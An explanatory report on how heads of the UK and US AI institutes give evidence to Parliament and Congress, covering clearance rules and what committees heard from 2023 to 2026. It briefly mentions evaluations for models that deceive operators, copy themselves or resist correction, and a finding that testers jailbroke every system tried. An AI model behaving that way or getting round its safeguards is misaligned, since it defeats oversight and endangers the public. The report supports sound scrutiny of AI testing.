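# Testimony to Parliament and Congress by the heads of the UK and US government AI institutes

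## How does a legislative committee hear from a government AI institute?

The United Kingdom and the United States each run a small government institute that tests frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Staff at both look for weak safeguards and for dangerous abilities, such as helping an attacker break into computer systems or make a chemical weapon. If a company agrees, they test its model before the public can use it, which is called pre-deployment testing.

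Legislators who want to know the test results can read the institutes' publications, write to a minister or call a witness. A witness usually answers in public and has to take follow-up questions. But a witness from an AI institute is also a government official, and both governments have some control over what their officials tell legislators. Few such appearances are on record. A serving director of the UK institute gave evidence to MPs in October 2026, but there is no known appearance before Congress by a serving US director.

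### Two institutes without regulatory powers

The UK institute began as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the Prime Minister and the technology secretary announced in April 2023. That November the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) turned it into a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute. DSIT's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it three jobs: evaluating advanced models, doing basic research on AI safety, and passing information between companies, governments and the public. Early evaluations would test for abilities that could help criminals or weapon-makers, and for the strength of the safeguards against such misuse. They would also cover harm to society, including biased outputs and manipulation, and loss of control, where a model deceives its operators, copies itself or resists correction.

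Ministers also set limits on the institute. It is "not a regulator", does not declare any system safe, and takes no responsibility for a decision to release one. It relied on companies' pledges for access to models. Labour promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that the government had still not introduced that legislation in October 2026. So when a director warns MPs about a model, the institute has no power of its own to stop the risk.

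On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, the technology secretary Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the Commons science committee. The institute would concentrate on risks with security implications: chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not work on freedom of speech or bias, although biased outputs had been on the 2023 list of things to evaluate. Kyle left those subjects to other programmes in the department. He mostly used "security" to mean protecting the country from what people might do with AI, whereas in the founding paper it had meant protecting AI systems from attack. He still treated loss of control as a concern, citing the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* on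 the possibility that risks would come from the models themselves.

Kyle also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and wrote that he had "instructed" the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any source, open or closed. The word "instructed" reflects the institute's position as a part of government that takes direction from a minister.

The US AI Safety Institute sat one level further down, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a standards agency in the Commerce Department. According to her official biography, NIST's *Elizabeth Kelly* (2024), its director ran the institute and also coordinated AI work across NIST, the department and the rest of government. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Commerce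 Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also check adversaries' models for backdoors and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. NIST (2025) told its advisory committee that month that CAISI would stay within NIST.

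Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Paulo Carvao (2025) read the new name as a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability, towards speed and global competitiveness. Chris MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the core mission was continuing. MacKenzie seems closer to right about testing, because CAISI's tasks still include the evaluations that a committee would most want to ask about. But a CAISI director is also charged with resisting foreign regulation, which members considering their own AI bill might want to bear in mind.

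CAISI rests on an executive decision, and the executive has kept changing it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the House Science Committee voted unanimously in June 2026 for a bill to write the centre into law. CAISI had hired and fired a director within days that April. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, stepped in as acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). In September President Trump ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). By October CAISI had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

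The centre's place in government was also changing. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would leave for the White House. A month later, two unnamed former officials said in an Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent leader. A committee that wanted to question its head that autumn would have had to invite the head of NIST.

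### How a UK inquiry runs

Select committees of the UK Parliament examine government, take evidence and publish reports. An inquiry normally opens with terms of reference and a call for evidence, to which companies, academics, campaigners and the government can reply in writing. Members and their staff read the submissions and decide whom to invite. The House of Commons' *Guidance for giving written or oral evidence* explains the later stages to witnesses, from preparation with committee staff to the session, the transcript and the committee's report to the House. Witnesses' answers at the session are called oral evidence. The committee publishes them as a transcript with numbered questions, so a footnote in the report can cite the exact answer on which a paragraph relies.

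The report is formally made to the House, though most of its recommendations are for the government. Under the Cabinet Office's *Giving Evidence to Select Committees* (2014), departments should aim to publish a considered government response within two months. They may take longer over a complex report if they write to the committee to explain why, but should take more than six months only in exceptional cases. The response can be a formal paper presented to Parliament, a letter or memorandum to the committee, or a statement in the House. Ministers must take a public position on a recommendation but do not have to accept it.

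### What the Osmotherly Rules let a director tell MPs

The same Cabinet Office guidance covers the invitation, the stage at which an AI institute's testimony can fail to happen. Officials call it the Osmotherly Rules, after E.B.C. Osmotherly, the civil servant who drew up the first version in 1980, according to UK Parliament's *Osmotherly Rules*. The Lords Constitution Committee's *The accountability of civil servants* explains that the guidance applies to committees of both Houses. The government's page, *Departmental evidence and response to select committees* (2010), lists the October 2014 text as the latest.

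Under the rules, civil servants answer to ministers and ministers answer to Parliament, so an official giving evidence speaks for the minister and not in a personal capacity. If a committee asks for a particular official, the minister is expected to agree. But the minister decides who can best represent them, and may propose somebody else or offer to attend in person. A committee that asks for the institute's director may therefore get a proxy witness, meaning a minister, senior official or adviser from outside the institute who describes its work. The committee could order the director to attend and ask the whole House to enforce the order. The Cabinet Office regards that as very exceptional, and even then the director would remain under ministerial instruction.

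A director who appears before a committee should, like other officials, be as forthcoming as possible on matters of fact, and withhold nothing that the government would have to release under a freedom of information request. Officials can explain a policy, the government's reasons for it and how far it has met its aims, but they should avoid discussing the merits of alternative policies or the advice they gave to ministers.

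The director of an AI institute can probably tell MPs what a test measured, how a model scored and whether a company gave access in time. If asked whether Parliament should make testing compulsory, the director should probably say that the question is one for the minister. The Cabinet Office has not ruled on this example, and the boundary between fact and policy is not sharp. Saying that a company refused access, for instance, would be a statement of fact, but MPs would also hear it as an argument for legislation.

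Ministers can also clear written evidence and briefing material beforehand. Some results are too sensitive for a public session, such as the details of how a model helped testers with a pathogen. The witness then tells the committee that they can answer only in confidence, and the committee decides whether to go into closed session or ask for a private memorandum. A security classification alone is not enough reason to refuse. This arrangement is sensible, but it leaves the public transcript incomplete, so an outsider cannot tell how much the committee learned.

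The rules allow some witnesses to speak more frankly. The civil servant formally responsible for a major project can tell a committee when a minister's intervention changed its cost or timetable, and an institute leader appointed to such a role could do the same. A committee can also call someone who has left the institute. Ministers prefer to send serving officials because former officials no longer represent the minister. The guidance asks former officials to keep to the same limits as serving ones when they discuss their old work.

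The Osmotherly Rules are a government document, as Richard Vize points out in Civil Service World, and Parliament has never endorsed them. A committee's power to send for "persons, papers and records" comes from the House itself. Departments may not discipline an official for giving evidence, since the House could treat that as contempt. Still, the minister has more say than the committee over who appears, because a committee cannot enforce a summons on its own.

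### How a US hearing runs

Hearings are the principal formal way for congressional committees to collect information early in policy making, according to *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (Sachs, 2004). A hearing may consider a bill, review how an agency is doing its job or investigate suspected wrongdoing. *House Committee Hearings* (Congressional Research Service, 2015) explains that House committee staff identify possible witnesses and often interview them before the chair sends a letter of invitation. Nobody has a right to appear. The minority party usually agrees on its witnesses informally with the majority, but House rules let it demand at least one day with witnesses it chooses. A committee can subpoena a person who declines, though it seldom does so outside an investigation. Witnesses generally submit written testimony in advance, make a statement and then take questions.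 The Senate has its own rules but follows much the same pattern.

The executive branch has the most control over the written text. *Legislative and Intergovernmental Affairs* (2009), an internal Commerce Department order, gives the department's legislative affairs office the chance to clear all testimony by departmental officials, including a CAISI director. The office also makes sure that they are ready for the hearing.

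Testimony about legislation must also go to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President. OMB's *Circular No. A-19* (2017) applies this rule to all executive agencies except those required by statute to send their views directly to Congress. In March 2025, OMB's director, Russell Vought, reminded agencies of the procedure in *Legislative Coordination and Clearance* (2025). OMB sends the draft to other affected agencies, settles disagreements and checks the text against administration policy and the President's budget, so that the administration "speaks with one voice". Budget-related testimony also needs clearance, under a separate circular, and OMB (2025) expects officials to support the President's budget decisions.

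These rules affect the questions that a committee deciding CAISI's future would most like to ask. At the June 2026 vote, Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called its $20 million a year for the centre "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. A CAISI director would have needed clearance to recommend a figure in testimony. If a hearing covered only test results, OMB's rules on legislation and budgets would not obviously apply, though Commerce could still review and clear the text.

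The executive has less control over spoken answers than over written ones. After the hearing, members can send written questions, known as questions for the record, and any reply that conveys a view on legislation goes back to OMB for review. A committee may do better with a written question if it wants a precise figure, but the hearing is probably its best chance to get a candid opinion.

A congressional hearing often leaves no published record beyond its transcript. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives* (2006), staff may follow up by summarising the testimony, drafting more questions and preparing the transcript for publication. The committee has no general duty to draw conclusions from what it heard. Most committee reports in Congress explain a bill on its way to the full chamber, so a hearing on AI safety that produces no bill can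 end without a report. The executive then has no recommendations to answer, whereas the British government is expected to respond to a select committee's recommendations within two months. American committees instead help write laws and set budgets, which gives them much more power than a British committee has through its recommendations, but makes the influence of any one witness harder to trace.

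### Following testimony through to a law or a budget

For testimony to have an effect by the formal route, a witness has to state a fact, the committee has to base a proposal on it, someone with power has to accept the proposal, and law or spending has to change as a result. Each step should leave a document.

| Step | UK record | US record |
|---|---|---|
| A witness states a fact | Numbered answer in the transcript | Written testimony, transcript or reply to a written question |
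| The committee uses it | Footnote in the report citing that answer | Report on a bill, the bill's findings, or members' remarks when they amend and vote on it |
| It supports a proposal | Recommendation whose reasoning relies on the answer | Clause in a bill, with something on record that ties it to the testimony |
| Those in power accept it | Government response | Votes in both chambers and the President's signature |
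| Law or spending changes | Act, regulations, budget or ministerial instruction | Statute in force or money appropriated |

Even a complete set of these documents would not prove that the testimony changed policy. Committees sometimes cite a witness in support of a view they already held. Governments tend to accept recommendations to do what they are already doing, so the date of the original plan matters as much as the acceptance. A minister may also have had a test result for months before any MP asked about it, because DSIT founded the UK institute partly to give the government information from the frontier of AI development. The case for crediting the testimony would be stronger if the minister named the committee's report as a reason for the policy, or if there were evidence that the policy did not exist before the report.

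The UK institute changed its name and focus in 2025 without any of these steps. Kyle announced the new focus at a conference in Munich and wrote to the committee chair ten days later.

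## What did UK committees hear about frontier AI in 2023 and 2024, and how did their reports use it?

Two select committees were already studying AI when ministers turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee was examining large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and reported in February 2024. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was conducting a broader inquiry into AI governance and published its final report that May.

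In September 2023, seven weeks before the institute existed, the Lords committee took oral evidence from Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who chaired the Taskforce and went on to chair the institute. The Commons committee questioned Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Emran Mian, a director general at DSIT. Neither man led the institute, and no institute leader is known to have appeared at any session of the Commons inquiry.

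### Hogarth before the Lords

Hogarth had been in the unpaid job for eleven weeks when he appeared at the inquiry's first public hearing on 12 September 2023. The transcript, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), lists three other witnesses on the panel: the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, a Cambridge professor of machine learning and a policy executive from Stability AI.

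Lord Hall of Birkenhead asked the panel what was hype and what was real over the next three years (Q3). Hogarth said that, if he had to choose, he would call the technology underhyped. He argued that investment was increasing computing power, which in turn was increasing models' abilities. The computing power available to a single model had grown by a factor of 100 million in a decade, he told peers, while investment in companies trying to build superintelligent AI had risen from $20 million to $20 billion. He expected the growth to slow a little but remain exponential, with perhaps a further millionfold increase within ten years, which he thought would yield "pretty breathtaking capabilities".

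Hogarth presented this as an extrapolation that would hold "if the last decade is anything to go by". At one point he also mentioned ten orders of magnitude over an unspecified period, so his figures are better read as a general direction of change than as a forecast. He did not say which dangerous abilities would appear or when. His team was less than three months old and, unsurprisingly, had no test results to offer.

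Hogarth was much firmer about who should do the testing (Q5). He thought companies had made an earnest effort to assess their own models, but that letting them mark their own homework was "not a tenable situation" given how powerful the technology was becoming. The Taskforce existed to give the state people who could test the models. When he arrived, the department had one researcher with a background in machine learning. By the time he testified, it had ten people with expertise in frontier AI, and he was trying to hire more, though private employers offered ten times the pay. The advisory board included both AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, because government already had specialists in cyber and biological attacks and the companies did not.

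Baroness Harding of Winscombe objected that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and she doubted that a team of AI researchers could build guardrails alone. Hogarth asked for patience. He said the Taskforce would deal with national security first, because people were warning of consequential increases in risk there, and would build up its other work in parallel. He denied that it was concerned only with risk.

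He did not take a firm position on some subjects. Asked whether Britain would ever have its own state-controlled language model, he said it was an open question whether training one for perhaps $100 million was a good use of taxpayers' money (Q11). He also gave arguments for and against open models, which developers release for anyone to download and adapt (Q10). He said closed models are opaque and can entrench the companies that own them, but open models cannot be recalled once they are released, and abusers had already adapted some image generators to make child sexual abuse material.

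Two other witnesses disagreed with parts of this picture, giving peers reasons to question Hogarth's priorities from the inquiry's first afternoon. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor, said he was "a little annoyed" by talk of a government without expertise, having advised it for seven years. He also pointed out that the Taskforce's £100 million was small compared with a public research budget of about £7 billion a year (Q8). Ben Brooks of Stability AI thought that people focused on ever larger models were overlooking the small, open ones that most businesses would end up using (Q3, Q6).

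### Clifford and Mian before the Commons

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee held its session on 8 November 2023, six days after the summit closed (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Clifford, who ran an investment firm, was leaving government that Friday (Q653). When Dawn Butler asked why he was not going to work for the new institute, he said his shareholders' patience was limited (Q682). Mian was a permanent official whose responsibilities covered digital technology in general.

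Clifford described the state of the technology much as Hogarth had, but looked less far ahead. OpenAI had finished GPT-4, then its most capable model, in the summer of 2022 at a rumoured cost of $60 million. Clifford expected several companies to release models in 2024 that had received 10 to 100 times that investment (Q655). He told MPs that more investment reliably produced more capable models, but that neither the government nor the developers could predict what a new model would be able to do in a particular field. He called the moment "the calm before the storm". But he said it was an open question whether the models already on sale could help somebody plan a biological attack from start to finish, and that the risk from current models was relatively low (Q663).

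Clifford thought AI would not reach human-level ability across every domain in the next year or two, but he said that very intelligent people in the field considered it possible within the decade (Q752).

Clifford's most useful evidence was about access, because he had helped to prepare the summit and could describe what the companies agreed there. Nine developers had agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release (Q659, Q699). Seven of them had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and the organisers had added the French company Mistral and one of Elon Musk's companies. Clifford gave two reasons for involving the state: private companies do not know enough about the worst cyber and biological threats to test for them, and they are under commercial pressure to release early. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4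 when it had no serious rival, and Clifford doubted that it could wait that long again.

Stephen Metcalfe asked how the testing would work in practice and whether a model could learn from the testers' questions (Q664, Q665). Clifford answered that testers should have a model in whatever form the public would get it. They should test the chatbot if the public would use a chatbot, try fine-tuning the model (training it further on their own data) if customers could do so, and have the whole model if the developer planned to release it. The companies had agreed not to keep a log of the testers' inputs, so a later version could not learn from them.

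Butler asked whether the developers had promised full access. Clifford replied that they had promised enough for the agreed tests, but that the agreement was not binding: "In theory, they can renege and walk away from it tomorrow" (Q687). Three leading developers had promised the Taskforce access earlier in the year, and officials were still negotiating the detailed terms with them. The institute was not asking for the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the public would not be getting those either.

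Mian explained why the government wanted an institute by repeating the point about homework and adding that the science of testing was so young that there was a strong case for public money (Q667). He told Butler that the institute was in many ways "fully up and running", since its researchers had presented early findings at each of the summit's roundtables (Q670). One question later, he would not call it fully operational, because much of the early work had not been peer reviewed and the team was still growing.

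Clifford reported the most concrete finding (Q688). Institute researchers had shown the summit that a model gave less ambitious advice when a user's message hinted that they were working class. Butler asked whether the committee could see the presentations, in private if necessary, and Mian said he would take the request away (Q689). MPs learned of the experiment from Clifford, who would leave government within three days. A member of the institute's staff could at least have described it to them.

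The committee's chair, Greg Clark, was more interested in what the institute would do for existing regulators. The US Vice-President, Kamala Harris, had announced a week earlier that the planned American institute would give regulators technical guidance on subjects such as labelling AI-generated content and preventing discrimination. Clark asked whether the British institute would do the same. Mian thought it slightly too early to say (Q707), but suggested that the institute might study whether AI in finance adds to the risk of a wider crisis and pass its findings to the relevant regulators. Clark took this to mean that Britain was behind, and Mian disagreed (Q711).

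Mian then had to defend ministers' decision not to introduce an AI bill. The committee had recommended a narrowly focused one in an interim report that summer, but the King's Speech, which sets out the government's legislative programme, had left it out the day before the hearing. Tracey Crouch asked whether Mian was ruling out an AI Act (Q723). He replied that it was not his "place as an official" to do so and that he was relaying the policy ministers had sent him to explain, in keeping with the rule that officials speak for ministers. Clark found it remarkable that no regulator needed its powers adjusted when AI was changing so quickly (Q737). He asked for the department's assessment of whether the data protection regulator had enough powers, but Mian could only offer to cover the point later.

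### A minister speaks for the institute

Three weeks later, on 28 November, the Lords committee held the last session of its inquiry. The institute was about a month old, but the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day records no testimony from its leaders. The minister for AI, Viscount Camrose, and two deputy directors from DSIT's policy staff appeared in their place.

Camrose listed the same three purposes as the institute's founding paper (Q134). The institute was appointing a chief executive and preparing for the next summit, in South Korea. Sam Cannicott, one of the officials, added that industry held almost all the knowledge of what the models could do, and that the institute would give government an independent view (Q135). Neither Camrose nor the officials reported a test result.

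Baroness Stowell of Beeston, who chaired the committee, suggested to Camrose that the government had moved from promoting AI to worrying about its safety. He accepted that the emphasis had shifted, and wished ministers could talk about safety and innovation equally (Q131). The Bishop of Leeds asked whether the institute employed ethicists. Camrose did not know (Q136), though a witness from the institute presumably would have. Cannicott said the institute would need to involve some because it planned to study harms to society. Harding had raised the same gap with Hogarth in September.

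The committee got a better answer about money, but only because a letter followed. Hogarth had told peers in September that the budget would go primarily on recruiting researchers (Q5), and Camrose now said that it went principally on people, along with computing power and secure premises. Harding asked for the split. In a letter of 8 December, which the committee quoted in its report, Camrose put the 2023–24 budget at £35.5 million, of which 86.6% was capital and 13.4%, or less than £5 million, was in the category that normally includes salaries. Neither oral answer had suggested this split, but the figures do not prove either answer wrong, since government accounts can class research, including researchers' pay, as capital.

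### Where Hogarth's answers went

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024. It had heard 41 witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence, so no individual was likely to dominate. Hogarth still appears in the footnotes of several chapters, so readers can trace where the report used his answers.

| What Hogarth told peers | How the committee used it |
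|---|---|
| Computing power for new models could grow by six orders of magnitude in a decade (Q3) | Quoted in support of a forecast that models will become larger and more capable (paragraph 16) |
| Open models cannot be recalled (Q10) | Cited as a drawback of open models (paragraph 31) |
| Government has to recruit experts from outside (Q5) | Cited before a recommendation for stronger safeguards against industry influence (paragraphs 44 to 50) |
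| He had sold investments to avoid conflicts of interest (Q7) | Discussed before a recommendation for more openness about such arrangements (paragraphs 52 to 57) |
| Abusers have adapted open image models (Q10) | Cited on AI-generated child abuse images (paragraph 120) |
| National security should come first (Q5) | Quoted shortly before the committee recommends a different balance (paragraphs 79 to 82) |

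The committee treated Hogarth as a good witness on where the technology was heading, though it did not use all his numbers. For past growth in computing power, it used a factor of 55 million from a DSIT paper instead of his 100 million. Parliament's public summary, *AI large language models have started a global discussion* (2024), lists the lower number among its key figures. The difference does not affect the argument, but the committee evidently preferred a written source where it had one.

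Peers disagreed with him on policy. They concluded that the government's attention was "shifting too far towards a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety", and asked ministers to return to the broader aims of their earlier AI strategy. They drew on other witnesses for this conclusion. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who gave evidence on 17 October 2023, thought the government had "pivoted" to a narrow focus on safety and security risks (Q30). Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai argued that people learn the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models, so a country without an industry would struggle to lead on safety (Q70). The government's chief scientific adviser, Dame Angela McLean, had told peers that the work remained balanced whatever the rhetoric (Q113). The committee listed several programmes that supported her view, but concluded otherwise.

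The report also urged ministers to appoint advisers to the institute with expertise beyond security, "including ethicists and social scientists". Hogarth had not asked for this. The recommendation took up Harding's criticism of his advisory board, because the answers Hogarth gave in September and the department gave in November were too weak to settle it.

The recommendation most directly connected with Hogarth was about conflicts of interest. He had invested in AI companies before taking the job. When Stowell asked how the department was managing the conflict (Q7), he said he had gone through every investment with its most senior official, Sarah Munby, and had sold holdings at some cost to himself. He welcomed more scrutiny. The inquiry's publication list, UK Parliament's *Large language models*, shows that Stowell wrote to Munby ten days after the hearing and again on 30 November. The committee's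 report praises Hogarth's public service and finds no suggestion of a link between his investments and government policy. But it recommends that people appointed to prominent AI posts disclose more about their arrangements for managing conflicts, and that the government confirm within six months that these arrangements are complete.

### Catastrophic risk and compulsory tests

The committee assessed danger using the government's National Risk Register, which classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage. It judged that language models were unlikely to cause such an event within three years, that is, by February 2027, but did not rule one out. It was more worried that nobody had agreed on the warning signs, which it called an intelligence blind spot. It considered fears of a threat to humanity as a whole exaggerated.

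Over the same three years it expected the models to make existing crimes and attacks easier and cheaper, with effects from minor to moderate. In the register, moderate means up to 200 deaths. The footnote to that judgement cites three witnesses from industry, along with regulators, research bodies and a government paper, but not Hogarth. One witness was Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere. The session's transcript from UK Parliament records that Stowell asked him where language models fell between limited and existential risk (Q22). Another was Chris Anley of the security firm NCC Group, who told peers that the models made attackers more efficient but did not give them a leap in ability (Q24).

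Hogarth and Anley differed more in emphasis than in substance. Hogarth sounded graver because he spoke of AI lowering the barriers to a biological attack, but that is also a way of making an existing threat easier to carry out. The committee chose Anley's calmer emphasis, though it had little to test either view against because nobody had given it any evaluation results.

Even so, peers wanted mandatory safety tests for models that were both high-risk and high-impact. They wrote that relying on voluntary commitments from a few companies would be "naïve" and would leave the government unable to respond if a dangerous ability appeared suddenly. Their call for mandatory tests goes further than anything Hogarth told them. He had argued that companies should not be the only judges of their own models, and a voluntary agreement to let the government test them would have met that objection. In September,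 Brooks, the company witness, came closest to predicting mandatory testing. He expected that the developers of the most powerful models would in future "have to go through that evaluation process" before release (Q10).

The Commons transcript contained the stronger argument for a legal duty. Clifford had told MPs in November that companies could abandon an agreement whenever they liked. If so, the government loses its access exactly when a company has something to hide or a rival to beat. The Lords reached the same conclusion without questioning him.

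Readers outside Parliament mostly noticed the committee's call for a change of emphasis. Antoniou (2024), in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*, summarised it as criticism of a disproportionate concern with AI safety. The summary is accurate, but it can obscure that the committee also wanted the government's testing of dangerous models to have legal force, which ministers did not want.

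### The government's replies to the Lords

The government answered in a letter dated 17 April 2024. The committee published the letter with the full response on 2 May, three months after its report and a month past the usual target. In the letter, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan (2024), used a phrase from the report's first conclusion to agree that language models would bring changes comparable to the invention of the internet, but this did not commit the government to anything.

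Stowell replied the same day with a letter (2024) in which she welcomed the government's agreement with the committee about the stakes, the trends and the overall approach. Her main public complaint was about copyright. According to UK Parliament's *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, she called the government's work on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" and accused it of avoiding a contentious choice. The notice's headline is a call for more action on copyright and market competition, with no mention of safety testing.

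Donelan wrote to Stowell again on 16 May 2024, defending the government's approach as balanced and referring her to a policy document on AI regulation from February. Mian had told MPs in November 2023 that ministers hoped to publish that document before the end of the year (Q727), so most of it must have existed before the Lords reported. It is therefore poor evidence that the committee changed anyone's mind.

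The House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records that peers debated the report on 21 November 2024 and that Lord Vallance replied for the new Labour government. Labour's manifesto had promised binding rules, which on paper put the party closer to the committee than the previous government had been. Neither government has passed a law to introduce the mandatory tests that the committee recommended.

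### The Commons committee's final report

The Commons committee published *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* on 28 May 2024, two days before Parliament dissolved for a general election. Its members supported the institute's work but were worried by suggestions that some developers had not let it test their models before release. They asked the government to state which models the institute had tested, what it had found and whether the developers had changed anything as a result. If a company had refused access, they wanted ministers to name it and publish its reasons.

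This is the recommendation in either report that bears most closely on the institute's access to models. Clifford had explained to MPs in November what the companies had promised, and the committee was now asking whether they had done it. But the Prime Minister had announced the promise publicly before Clifford appeared, so members could have asked the same question without his evidence. The worry about refusals did not come from his evidence or Mian's. Clifford had said that all nine companies signed in good faith, so the committee was departing from the reassuring part of the official account.

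The committee's remedy, naming the companies that refused, does fit the less reassuring part of the evidence. The committee thought a refusal would break the agreement made at the summit, but Clifford had already told members that the agreement was not law. Naming companies was probably the strongest sanction available without a new act, because the government could embarrass them but not compel them. The committee also wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if voluntary commitments and existing regulators proved inadequate, which was a looser demand than the bill it had sought in 2023.

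The report came too late for the ministers whose policy it examined, so the government elected in July had to reply to it. That government had made none of the promises at Bletchley Park. There is no known official list of companies that refused the institute access.

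## Who spoke for the UK institute between its renaming and September 2026?

Ministers spoke for the institute, sometimes with help from their department's most senior official. No serving member of its staff is known to have given oral evidence between February 2025, when Peter Kyle renamed it, and a hearing on 13 October 2026. Matt Clifford, who had described the institute to MPs in 2023, appeared before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in September 2025. But the committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025) lists him as chair of that agency, which funds high-risk research.

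In the letter explaining the new name, Kyle had promised to keep both Houses informed about the institute's work. Members who submitted written questions about it sometimes received little information. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the institute would receive statutory powers. The minister, Clark (2025), replied in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should supervise most AI systems at the point of use, and did not mention the institute. In October a peer asked about giving it binding regulatory functions. Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, did describe its research, which covered cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems.

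Committees could press ministers harder in person, and they had five chances to do so between December 2025 and July 2026. Nobody brought up the institute at two of those sessions.

### The science committee did not ask

Both silent sessions took place at the Commons science committee, which had more reason than most to ask about the institute. Kyle had addressed his letter to its chair, Chi Onwurah, and its predecessor had wanted ministers to name any company that refused the institute access. On 3 December 2025 members questioned a technology secretary for the first time in almost a year, and the first time since the renaming. Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, came with Emran Mian, who had answered MPs' questions about the new institute in 2023 and was now permanent secretary, the department's top official.

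The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's transcript, *Work of the Secretary of State* (2025), has 83 numbered questions on topics including research budgets, drug prices, online safety and digital identity. With the session already running over, Allison Gardner asked about the private firms that check AI systems for bias and other faults (Q80). Onwurah then asked for a yes or no on whether there would be an AI bill (Q81). Kendall said she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" instead of one all-encompassing bill, and Onwurah took that as a no.

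Kendall and Mian returned on 8 July 2026 for another 105 questions, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2026). Most of the first 29 were about physics funding, and the later discussion of AI covered chatbots, deepfakes and data centres. Three weeks earlier, however, a minister had told peers that the institute was among the few organisations to have had access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release, according to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

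These were general sessions on a department with a very wide brief, and MPs understandably raised what their constituents were writing to them about. The transcripts show what members chose to ask, and do not suggest that Kendall or Mian avoided the subject. Still, in 188 numbered questions across the two sessions, the committee never followed up its predecessor's recommendation about companies that refused access.

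### Narayan and the human rights committee

Onwurah did ask about the institute, but as a guest at another committee's meeting. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, was finishing an inquiry into AI regulation. Its final witness, on 25 February 2026, was Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI. The transcript, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), was published before Narayan or the members had the chance to correct it.

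Baroness Chakrabarti asked how the government manages risks while developers are still designing a system (Q100). Narayan said that general laws on privacy and equality already applied, and that the institute added a deeper understanding of models before their release. It also spoke often to Ofcom, the communications regulator. Chakrabarti then asked which regulators could block a dangerous system. He could think of only one example, a 2025 data law that sets conditions for automated decisions about people. In other areas, he said, regulators mostly checked compliance afterwards. Chakrabarti pointed out that medicines need approval before they can be sold, but Narayan thought AI was more like the internet. She later told him that three regulators had said they could not refuse a new AI product (Q110), and he again cited the government's ability to assess models early.

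That answer has two weaknesses. Chakrabarti was asking about approval, and the institute can examine a model before release but cannot withhold approval. Also, the committee's concern in this inquiry was discrimination, and Kyle had told Parliament in his letter a year earlier that the institute would not work on bias. Narayan did not mention this when he offered the institute as a safeguard.

A December 2025 report had found that testers could jailbreak every system they tried, or get it to ignore its safeguards. Onwurah asked whether Narayan was confident that the UK could cope with frontier AI, whether there was a plan to put the institute on a statutory footing, and why it had changed its name (Q104).

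On the change of name, he warned that his information was second-hand because it happened before his time. He said that AI had growing implications for national security and that ministers wanted the institute to keep them in mind. He added that the name had probably helped it recruit certain kinds of people, and that its new leaders had experience of national security assessments. On the jailbreaks, he praised the quality of the institute's staff but said he would never be so complacent as to call himself deeply confident. On powers, he called the institute "unparalleled globally in its access to models pre-deployment" and saw no reason to change its design, though he would keep the question under review.

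The committee heard the jailbreak finding from Onwurah, and the minister neither disputed nor explained it. The finding is hard to interpret without knowing how long the jailbreaks took. A safeguard that takes an expert team weeks to defeat gives some protection, but it counts as jailbroken just like one that fails in ten minutes and gives almost none. A member of the testing team could have told the committee which case was closer to the truth and whether newer models took longer to jailbreak.

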